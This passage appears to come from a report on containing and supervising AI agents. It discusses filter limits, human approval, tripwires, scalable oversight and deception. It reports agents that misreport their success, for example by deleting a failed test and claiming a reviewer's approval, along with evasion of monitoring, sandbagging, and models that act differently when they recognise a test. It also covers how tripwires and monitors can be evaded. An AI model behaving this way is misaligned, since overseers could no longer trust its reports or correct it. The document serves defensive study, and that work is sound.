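Anyone can confirm a violation of the rule "never send the records" by watching it happen. No general method can confirm every violation, or every case of compliance, for the rules "the output never depends on a secret" and "every customer eventually gets an answer". Pérez-Acle advises writing rules that a program satisfies by visibly doing something, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. But a billing program could satisfy such a rule and then charge the wrong amount, so the rules that are easiest to confirm may not be the ones a company most needs.

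### Systems that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept the impossibility proof for arbitrary systems and propose building only systems that are certain to stop. A neural network with a fixed number of layers is one example, because it does a fixed amount of calculation for each answer. If its input is *L* bits long, somebody could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and check every answer.

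The question then has an answer, but finding it this way is infeasible because a request of only 100 characters, at 8 bits each, has about 10²⁴¹ possible versions. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest using a "judge" function to check each output as the system produces it and replace any that fail with a harmless stock answer. They call the result an aligned system, but in the terms used here it is containment, because the judge works regardless of how the model inside tends to behave. The company pays for the judge's running time and loses any useful answer that the judge rejects.

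An agent can break this guarantee because it calls its model repeatedly, and nothing ensures that the loop ends. Melo and colleagues restore the guarantee with a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps. If the billing agent gets 500 steps, it will stop, but perhaps halfway through the repair. A judge that looks at one output at a time could also approve each of the 500 steps even if together they do harm.

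The main remaining difficulty is defining the judge. For the billing repair, the judge would need a general definition of a backdoor, which nobody has. Melo and colleagues also stress that being able to decide whether a system is aligned doesn't make it aligned. The same construction with a different judge would produce a provably misaligned system.

Self-modification also limits what can be guaranteed. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that someone could in principle check a general AI at a single moment, but that no algorithm can establish that the result still holds after the AI changes itself. If another general AI supervises it, the supervisor has the same problem. A company can avoid this by forbidding an agent to change its own model or control software and checking each new version as a new system, but the agent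 then couldn't improve itself as it works.

### Filters weaker than the model

Many AI companies filter a model's inputs to block harmful requests, or its outputs to block harmful answers. These filters are attractive because they can be much smaller and cheaper than the model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied what such filters can achieve.

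Their main theorem is that there are language models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful requests from innocent ones. It relies on these assumptions:

- The filter's designers can try out the model beforehand, but the filter does not have full access to the model's internals when it is in use.
- The filter must let innocent requests through with high probability, so it can't simply refuse everything.
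- There are many different innocent requests.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but take a set amount of computing time to solve, with no shortcut.

Nobody has proved the last assumption, but cryptographers often rely on assumptions of this kind. Ball and colleagues prove that even much more powerful filters fail if the model cooperates with the attacker.

They also prove that for any model, there is a second model and a measure of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful but no efficient filter on answers can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. However, the result assumes that neither the filter nor the model can consult the measure of harm, which represents real-world consequences. If harm is easy to recognise in the text, a filter is easy to build. The theorem is about less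 obvious cases, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

These theorems show that such models can exist, not that any company has one. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but they point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have sometimes led to real attacks, including a theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum in 2016. That is a good reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee, but it isn't evidence of how often real filters fail.

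This result applies to containment filters, but only those that have to judge meaning. A sandbox that blocks all network traffic doesn't have to interpret it. A company can also avoid the result by breaking one of its assumptions. If the billing agent accepts only 20 fixed requests, a harmful request can no longer hide among many innocent ones, but staff can't ask for anything else. Or the company could use a filter as powerful as the model, which might double the computing needed. Ball and colleagues ask how anyone would align such a filter, and why a company that trusted it would still need the untrusted model.

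A third option is to let the filter examine the model's internals. The theorems don't rule this out, but they give no evidence that it would work.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

If a simple checker refuses too much, a company might use a highly capable AI as the checker instead. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that such a system cannot have all of these properties:

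- Accuracy: it never gives a wrong answer, although it may answer "don't know".
- Trust: a group of people assume that it is accurate.
- Human-level reasoning: it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

For any system *A*, we can write a program *G* that queries *A* about whether *G* always stops. *G* loops forever if *A* outputs yes, and stops otherwise. An accurate *A* cannot output yes, because that would make the answer false, so *G* stops. Anyone who assumes that *A* is accurate can therefore prove that *G* stops, but *A* can never give that answer. This short version assumes that *A* always gives the same answer to the same question and never runs forever, but the full proof does not.

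A person must trust *A* to complete the proof. Teaching *A* the right answer about *G* doesn't help, because the improved system will have its own version of *G*. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to checking whether a program enters a harmful state, as long as *A* always finishes and does no harm itself. They also allow *A* to give probabilities that may be off by up to 25 percentage points. Even then, there is a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time, but *A* always declines to answer about it.

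The result depends heavily on the definition of human-level reasoning. A system that solved every useful problem in the world but failed on *G* would not qualify. People have an advantage only because the puzzle is about *A*, and a person could not solve a similar puzzle about their own predictions. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people reason better than AI in general, and they accept that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

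The theorem limits what a system can work out, not what barriers can do, so it matters for containment only when one AI checks another's programs. The easiest requirement to drop is human-level reasoning in this strict sense. A checker that answers "don't know" about programs that consult it would lose very little, because an ordinary billing repair has no reason to consult the checker. The company could also ban programs that include a copy of the checker or contact it over a network, which would exclude this counterexample.

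### Helping defenders without helping attackers

Containment can also mean limiting the dangerous advice an AI gives to people. If an AI describes a flaw in the billing program, the description helps the company to fix the flaw and a thief to exploit it. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, studied whether an AI could give advice that helps only the company. They model a defender and an attacker in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. An AI with far more computing power advises them. They prove that these conditions cannot all hold:

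1. The AI is as helpful as possible, so its advice lets the defender find the best strategy in every game.
2. The AI is less than maximally harmful, meaning that in at least one game the attacker still can't find the best strategy.
3. The AI doesn't know whom it is advising, so everyone gets the same advice.

The reason is that the two sides' best strategies are closely related. In almost all such games, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving linear equations, which is probably much easier than finding it from scratch. The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve these equations and any problem that the defender can. The second condition is very weak, since a single game is enough to satisfy it, which makes the theorem stronger.

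The conflict is less severe if the AI holds back some of its help. Mattsson and colleagues also consider games in which the players lack information rather than computing power. One has four equally likely situations, and knowing the situation lets the defender win in two of them and the attacker in the other two. The defender wins half the time whether the AI reveals everything or nothing, but three quarters of the time if the AI announces the situation only when this helps the defender. By the same logic, an AI could publish the flaws that companies can fix immediately and keep quiet about the rest.

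Attackers may also adapt to the AI's presence. In another, non-zero-sum example, giving the defender private advice lowers its payoff from 3 to 2, because the attacker expects the advice and changes strategy.

This result concerns misuse rather than escape, since the AI in the theoretical model is trying to help the defender. The result assumes that everyone gets the same advice, which is the most practical assumption to drop. Some developers already offer their newest models only to approved users at first. An AI could also ask questions that a real defender could answer more easily than an attacker, although attackers might learn to imitate defenders. It could also give less precise advice, but that would hurt honest users too.

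For the billing repair, the company knows who its programmers are and can have the agent report flaws only to them. That protection fails if an outsider takes over the agent through prompt injection.

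## Human supervision: approval, review and interruption

People can object to something that breaks none of the prewritten rules that filters and proofs apply. Suppose the billing agent ends the double charges by never retrying a failed payment. The repair passes its tests and leaks nothing, but anyone who knows the business would reject it because a customer whose connection drops now gets the order free. A person might also have caught the two attacks that got past Randori, in which one payment request replaced another, because users usually know whom they mean to pay.

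*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the general case for supervising agents while they work. Agents are useful because nobody has to spell out each step, but this also means nobody can list in advance everything they might do wrong. Thoroughly testing long sequences of actions costs more than most companies could afford, and people who check only the finished output miss many errors.

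### What each form of supervision can undo

The main forms of supervision differ in when they act, and therefore in what harm they can prevent.

| Form | How it works | What it can prevent or undo | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The agent waits until a person permits an action | Any harm from that action, if the person recognises it | Harm from actions that need no approval |
| Review | A person checks the finished work or the log | Reversible changes, such as a faulty edit | A leak, or a refund the recipient has spent |
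| Interruption | A person stops the agent while it works | Later steps | Steps already taken |
| Tripwire | Software stops the agent when a chosen event occurs | Later steps, even if nobody is watching | Harm that sets off no tripwire, or that is complete when one goes off |

Of the three methods, only approval can stop the first harmful action, and only if the agent waits for it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control". Claude Code did not always wait. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had consented to anything. The company fixed them by making Claude Code ignore a project's settings until the user says they trust the folder.

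Review can come too late, because correcting an agent's mistake may not undo the harm it has caused. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents, describes an agent from the app-building company Lovable that wrote a login check backwards, so it admitted the people it should have kept out. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

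A reviewer may not find out that an agent has done something that needs undoing. Anthropic notes that after hidden instructions lead an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

### The cost of approving every action

Suppose the billing agent takes 200 actions an hour and a supervisor needs 30 seconds to judge each one. Each hour of the agent's work would then require 100 minutes of review, so the company would have to hire a second supervisor or slow the agent to 120 actions an hour.

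If the billing agent's requests fell by 84%, as Claude Code's permission prompts did after it added a sandbox, its supervisor would get 32 requests an hour, which would take 16 minutes to review. One person could then supervise three such agents but do little else. This estimate is probably optimistic, because a sandbox mostly removes the easy requests. If the remaining ones took two minutes each, the supervisor would need 64 minutes for each hour the agent runs, so one person would again not be enough.

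Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one the more they saw. This approval fatigue appeared within weeks of the product's launch.

The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show that people were careless, because a perfect supervisor would approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. The protection depends on which requests people refuse. Someone who refused 7% at random would have the same approval rate but would catch, on average, only 7% of the harmful requests.

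Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which software approves the safer actions without asking the user. It catches about 83% of overeager actions, meaning those that go beyond what the user wanted. If each overeager action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that overreached four times would get at least one past the check about 53% of the time. Auto mode takes almost none of the user's time, but an action it misses now goes ahead without any person having seen it.

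Experienced users let Claude Code act without asking roughly twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. That seems a sensible use of their attention, as long as they can tell when the agent is going wrong. Anthropic expects that judgment to get harder as agents write more ambitious commands and work in groups.

*The CASE Framework* (2026) argues that unaided supervision fails for a mathematical reason. It borrows a principle from cybernetics, the study of control systems, that a controller needs at least as much variety as the thing it controls:

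*H*(*O*) ≥ *H*(*A*)

Here *H*(*A*) measures the variety of the agent's behaviour that needs regulating, and *H*(*O*) the variety of the oversight system. *H*(*A*) grows rapidly as tools and agents are added, while a person's capacity stays fixed. The conclusion is too strong if the only aim is to prevent harm, because a stop button is a single response that works against any number of different mistakes. But somebody still has to notice the mistake in time, and the argument does apply to that task. *The CASE Framework* recommends measuring how much a team can oversee and refusing to deploy agents beyond that limit.

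### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested supervision directly by having 36 people each use a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. The instructions warned participants that passing those tests did not prove the code was right.

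Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result. Most of the failures came from people who checked the code but checked the wrong thing.

| How far participants got | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

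They fixed the other two defects by different routes.

One task was a billing program in which the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, and neither would asking the agent in general terms to check its work. A participant could expose the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Participants fixed this defect 75% of the time, but they fixed the defect in the hardest task only 8% of the time. A single catch rate for human supervision therefore means very little without a description of the fault.

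Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. They were judging a whole function rather than a single command, but the comparison still suggests that 30 seconds per action is too short.

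Programming skill also helped, with beginners fixing 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This is a problem for companies that hope an agent will let less skilled staff do the work of programmers, because those staff are also the least able to check what it produces.

A visible failure made people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the tests had failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, people will watch an agent less closely as it becomes more reliable.

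Participants also improved from 28% to 51% after seeing how their first three solutions had done, though practice may explain part of this. A company could try something similar by planting known faults in the agent's work and telling supervisors which ones they missed.

A clearer display may not make human review more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the usual step-by-step record, people missed small errors that had large effects. A new display, which showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. This could make supervision worse, because people would trust their judgments more even though those judgments were no more accurate.

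*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks and indirect measures. One of Dissanayake's participants said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more in serious work. Real supervisors may therefore check more than participants did, but they also have other things to do and must find faults in programs thousands of times longer than those in the study. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

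### Stopping an agent at work

At 200 actions an hour, the billing agent acts every 18 seconds. A supervisor who takes 30 seconds to understand an action will usually decide on it after the next action has started. If a bad repair is already live and the program sends 50 bills a second, it will send 1,500 wrong bills in those 30 seconds.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* also found problems other than speed. Some agents never paused at a point where a person could step in. In 38 of 152 cases, the agent could carry on through several steps without revealing the failure to the user. In incidents where the agent had less autonomy, the most common failure of intervention was that the agent continued, or did something worse, after the user objected (25 of 42 cases).

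Typing "stop" into the conversation works only if the model complies. Ending the agent's process or cancelling its passwords works regardless of what the model does, so only these count as containment. The company also needs to know what else the agent has started, because a scheduled job or a second agent may keep running after the original agent has stopped.

Interrupting an agent can itself do damage. If a supervisor stops the billing agent while it is converting customer accounts to a new format, half of them may be unreadable to the program. Databases can avoid this by applying a group of changes all together or not at all, but this protection doesn't cover emails the agent has sent or calls it has made to outside services.

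### Microsoft's draft code

Some developers want models that cooperate when people stop them. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company's models must not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people. They must stay within the bounds their operators set and not expand their own goals. Any agent they delegate work to must also accept shutdown.

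The draft also says that a model must fail its task rather than work around rules that stand in the way, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). If the billing agent could not get its library from an approved source, it would have to stop and leave the program unrepaired. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face show what can happen when models work around the rules instead.

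Such a code is a form of alignment, but it could make containment easier, since a model that gives up when blocked tests the barriers less. Nobody knows yet whether the code will work. Microsoft opened the draft to public consultation for six weeks and plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

### Tripwires

A tripwire stops the system automatically, so it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. It could shut down the billing agent as soon as the agent tried to open the payroll. The company could also add an invented customer to its records and cut the network connection if that name appeared in outgoing traffic, since no legitimate repair would require sending it.

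Anthropic used a simpler version as an alarm. After its February exercise, staff posted the malicious prompt on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Staff then added distinctive text to the discussion so they would notice if an agent read it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed tripwires for much more capable systems in *Superintelligence*. Babcock and colleagues reply that an AI with full control of its hardware might bypass or remove them. They propose putting the tripwires behind a security boundary inside the container, where the AI can neither disable them nor find out what they are. The agent's own log is therefore a bad place for a tripwire.

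They also suggest that an alarm may have to leave out details of what happened. If the AI can choose the text that sets off the alarm, it can choose what the investigator reads, so a full report would let it address people outside. But an investigator with fewer details will take longer to find the cause.

False alarms limit how sensitive a tripwire can be. Suppose a tripwire gives a false alarm once in 10,000 actions. An agent that takes 1,600 actions in a working day would stop needlessly about once every six days, which is tolerable. A company with 50 such agents would have eight false alarms a day. If real attempts are rare, nearly every alarm will be false, and the people who restart the agents will learn to restart them without checking the cause.

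### When the AI is more capable than its supervisor

Dissanayake's participants were checking code that many of them could have written. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when the supervisor is less capable than the system it supervises. They used language models in both roles, so their results apply to people only by analogy. In each of four games, a supervisor called the Guard plays against an opponent called Houdini:

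- Mafia: villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating the others.
- Debate: a judge decides which of two debaters is right, without seeing the text they are arguing about.
- Backdoor Code: a reviewer looks for hidden behaviour in a program.
- Wargames: a monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company, while a third model narrates the results.

They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If *G* is the Guard's rating in a game, *H* is Houdini's and *d* = (*H* − *G*)/400, then

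*P*(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10ᵈ)

With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time. If Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins once in 11 games.

Engels and colleagues used a model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences, as the measure of its general ability. For each role in each game, they fitted a line relating this score to the model's rating in the game. They then used these lines to predict how often supervision would succeed with a gap of 400 points in general ability.

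| Game | Predicted success of supervision |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The rates generally fall further as the gap widens.

The predictions allow for supervision in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller capability gaps make each stage safer, but every stage has to succeed. Suppose the Guard has a 400-point advantage in a game against a Houdini of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability is worth one point in the game. If Houdini is 400 points more capable, direct supervision works 50% of the time. With two stages of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time individually, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four stages of 100 points, each succeeds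 85% of the time, and all four succeed 52% of the time.

Backdoor Code is the game closest to the billing repair. In it, general ability improved a model's skill at planting backdoors more than its skill at finding them. The more capable models gained mostly by writing backdoors that worked, and their working backdoors were no better hidden than those of other models. Even the strongest attackers did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest reviewers, so the 10% prediction seems to depend on extending the fitted lines beyond the games that Engels and colleagues ran. The general direction of the results is more believable than any of the percentages. The backdoors were simple enough that people would often have spotted them, and the models are from 2025 or earlier and were deceptive only because their prompts told them to be.

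Even a small failure rate matters when supervision is repeated many times. If each round had an independent 1% chance of failing with permanent consequences, the chance of at least one such failure would reach 50% after about 69 rounds.

### Persuasion

An AI might also talk its supervisor into giving permission. In 2002, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tested this by playing a boxed AI in text conversations with two volunteers who doubted that anything could persuade them to release it. Both released it. Yudkowsky later played three more games for money and won one. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret. Babcock and colleagues cite these conversations as evidence that human factors make containment difficult.

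Three releases in five games is very little evidence. Even with a random sample of players, which this wasn't, the result would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Releasing the imaginary AI also did no real harm. Because of the secrecy, nobody else can check which arguments worked or train supervisors to resist them. The games do show that a person's certainty that they would never give in is weak evidence that they won't.

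Recent experiments are far larger, but they measure changes of opinion, not decisions to release anything. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found a larger benefit from tailoring in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. The larger this benefit is, the more a company gains by hiding facts about supervisors from the AI.

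The wargames that Engels and colleagues ran had more reassuring results. More capable models were better at monitoring but hardly better at escaping, even though the escaping AI often tried to manipulate the company's staff. However, the staff were fictional characters narrated by another model, so this is weak evidence about real people.

An attacker may not need to be unusually persuasive. In Anthropic's February exercise, an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague was enough.

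A company can make persuasion less useful by separating the people who talk to the agent from those who can publish its work. It could also rotate supervisors, or require the agent to submit requests on a fixed form with no room for argument. But the form would also prevent the agent from explaining why an unusual repair is the right one.

### Saving approval for what cannot be undone

The best response to approval fatigue is to ask people for approval less often, and only on things that matter. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that an agent makes many changes but few real decisions, so human effort should go to the decisions.

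This would let the billing agent read files, edit code and run tests in the sandbox without approval, because the company can discard all of that work. The agent would need a person's approval to publish a repair, delete records, issue refunds or send anything to customers. If that came to three requests an hour, the supervisor could spend ten minutes on each, or 30 minutes in total, whereas glancing at everything would take 100 minutes.

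The saving depends on correctly sorting reversible actions from irreversible ones. The agent should not do the sorting, because it could label a harmful action as reversible. A fixed list in the action interface is safer. Some actions are hard to classify. A company can refund a wrong charge, but the customer may still be left with an overdraft fee. Removing a backdoor does not recover records that somebody has already taken through it.

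Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. Each of the agent's edits is reversible, but publishing puts them all into effect at once, so whoever approves the publication has to judge the whole repair. Dissanayake's participants failed at this kind of checking more than half the time. When they succeeded, they needed about ten minutes, and their programs were much shorter.

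Companies can sometimes make an action easier to reverse. If the billing program has 100,000 customers, the company could first release the repair for 1% of them and hold their bills for a day. If the repair charged those customers twice, it would produce 1,000 wrong bills, which staff could cancel before any customer paid them. But those customers would get their bills a day late, and everyone else would wait longer for the repair and might keep being charged twice in the meantime.

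## Deception and the value of test results

Releasing a repair to a few customers first is a good defence against honest mistakes, because a common fault will probably show up among those customers. It works much less well against a fault that the agent knows about and has hidden.

### What counts as deception

Deception is behaviour by an AI system that gives its overseers a false belief and serves the system's own aim. The aim can be ordinary. An agent rewarded in training for finishing tasks may misreport a failure so that the task is marked complete. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) uses a related word, scheming, for an AI that "covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend". A model that plants a backdoor because a tester told it to is not deceiving that tester.

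Suppose the billing agent stays inside its sandbox, uses only the actions it has permission for, and submits a repair that ends the double charges and passes every test. The repair also leaves 20 customers without any bill at all. This could have happened in several ways:

- Error: the agent never noticed the problem, and its report is sincere.
- Recklessness: the agent saw signs that some customers might go unbilled and submitted the repair anyway, without hiding them.
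- Deception: the agent knows about the 20 customers but reports that everyone is charged exactly once, so that the company will accept its work.

None of these is an escape, because only the repair the company had asked for left the sandbox. An agent can also escape without deceiving its overseers, for instance by breaking out and reporting it.

The code may be identical in all three cases, but the remedies differ. More varied tests will catch more errors, but a deceptive agent can put the flaw where it expects the tests to miss it.

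Real cases are often hard to classify. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found recklessness but no attempt at concealment in the four incidents it covers. The UK AI Security Institute's incident in July is less clear, because Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. This deceived an outsider, but not necessarily the institute. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Those attacks are hard to call an honest mistake, but they don't establish that the model was trying to mislead its overseers.

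Misleading reports also turn up in everyday programming. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Around 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and around 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to update and then listed the tests as converted. Its written reasoning mentioned the deletion, so it had not overlooked it. Other agents claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work when it had not.

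### What 300 clean tests establish

Suppose the company tries the agent on 300 billing faults and finds nothing wrong with any of the repairs. If the tests are independent, the company can be 95% confident that the agent's failure rate is below about 1%, by the same calculation that gave a bound of 0.1% from 3,000 failed attacks. As a rule of thumb, *n* tests without a failure give a bound of 3/*n*, so a bound of one in a million requires about three million tests.

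If some tests fail, statisticians can use the Clopper–Pearson method, which sets the bound at the highest failure rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing so few failures. One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. Moon and Varshney mention C³LLM, a system that applies this method to multi-turn conversations and finds risks that single-turn tests miss.

At ten minutes per test, 300 tests take 50 hours. Three million take 57 years, or three weeks if 1,000 copies of the agent work at once. The computing may be affordable, but someone would also have to invent three million billing faults that differ enough to count as independent tests.

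The bound covers only the failures that the company detects. If its checks catch 40% of flawed repairs, 300 clean results put the true failure rate below about 2.5%, not 1%. The 2.5% figure holds only if the agent's flaws are no harder to catch than average, but a deceptive agent would choose flaws that are harder to catch.

### When the agent recognises the test

The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real work. Suppose it submits flawed repairs only when it believes the job is real, and does so at a rate of *q*. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, the testers will see a failure rate of (1 − *r*)*q*. If it also mistakes a share *f* of real jobs for tests, its failure rate in real use will be (1 − *f*)*q*. The company therefore has to multiply its bound by

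(1 − *f*) / (1 − *r*)

With 300 clean tests, this gives:

| Tests the agent recognises | Real jobs it mistakes for tests | Upper bound on failures in real use |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1% |
| 90% | None | 10% |
| 90% | 50% | 5% |
| 99% | None | Almost 100% |

If the agent recognises 90% of the tests, the company can restore a bound of 1% by running ten times as many. If it recognises all of them, even three million clean tests provide no evidence about how it behaves in real use. An agent could get the same result without being good at spotting tests if it treated every job as a test until it saw clear evidence that the job was real.

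A model can also behave worse when it recognises a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may misbehave because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. In a test of ability, it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. So a model that recognises a test can appear safer, more dangerous or less capable than it is.

### How often models suspect a test

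Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

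The 96% figure alone doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real work. We would also need to know how often it has the same suspicion in real use. Li and colleagues showed 12 models transcripts from a collection of 746 and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Given one of each at random, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones are probably better.

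In the same study, six of the models judged real coding sessions, and about half of their answers wrongly called the session a test. A model that makes this mistake so often might consider that it is being tested in nearly every evaluation, without being especially good at telling tests from real use.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat their results as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted. But this assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. A deceptive model would have a reason to pretend that it couldn't tell.

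### Awareness and intent

A model's noticing a test is not evidence of bad intent, but containment is harder to assess if the model then acts differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for the desirable property, which is that the model behaves consistently whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic asks for this in its written guidance for Claude. It allows Claude to say that it suspects a test but advises it to act as if the consequences may be real.

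Some evidence suggests that a model's awareness of being evaluated often has only a small effect on its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study that found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only 5 of 25 models, and another in which a model's stated awareness had a limited effect on what it did.

Anthropic's figures for its newest models are less comforting. In 43% of the automated audits of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal states linked its awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema complains, Anthropic doesn't report whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made, or by how much. The model might have taken more care in all of them, or hidden something in a few. The 43% and the 96% measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't mean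 much.

Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in re-creations of the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two candidate explanations are better training and the models' awareness that they were being tested. It is unsettling that two organisations with so much access to the models can't resolve this.

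A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case where an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often. If the model had had the same suspicions but voiced them less, the evaluator might have gone ahead, and the results would have been no more reliable.

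### Which guarantees survive

A deceptive agent can choose what it tells people, but it can't use deception to send data over a missing network cable. Moon and Varshney compare their verified interface to a reactor's control rods, which drop by gravity when active control fails and work regardless of what went wrong in the reactor. The table shows whether each containment method also works regardless of what went wrong.

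| Method | What happens to its guarantee if the agent is deceptive |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | Survives, as far as the sandbox is sound |
| Withholding data | Survives, because the agent can't leak records it has never received |
| Verified action interface | Survives for forbidden actions, but permits false reports |
| Machine-checked proof of the repair | Survives for the properties in the specification, if the agent didn't choose them |
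| Counterfactual oracle | Fails if the system pursues something other than its specified reward |
| Tests of the agent | Lapse if the agent behaves differently in tests |
| Human review | Weakens, because the agent can hide the flaw and explain it away |
| Ending the agent's process | Still works, but somebody first has to notice a reason to do it |
| The agent's own answers | No guarantee |

Deception weakens containment methods that depend on people learning something true from the agent's behaviour, but methods that limit the effects of its actions still work. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) draws the same practical lesson, saying that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

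Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that we can't contain what we can't see. The claim holds for harm done through permitted actions, like the repair that leaves 20 customers unbilled, but it is too strong for barriers that don't need to recognise an attack, such as withholding customer records.

Even a sandbox depends indirectly on the model's honesty. Its guarantee is usually empirical, and part of the evidence comes from asking models to break out. If a model deliberately fails, the company will believe the sandbox is stronger than it is. Anthropic's rule that testers should have the model try to escape before each test has this weakness. Testers can reduce this weakness by also using human attackers or models from other developers.

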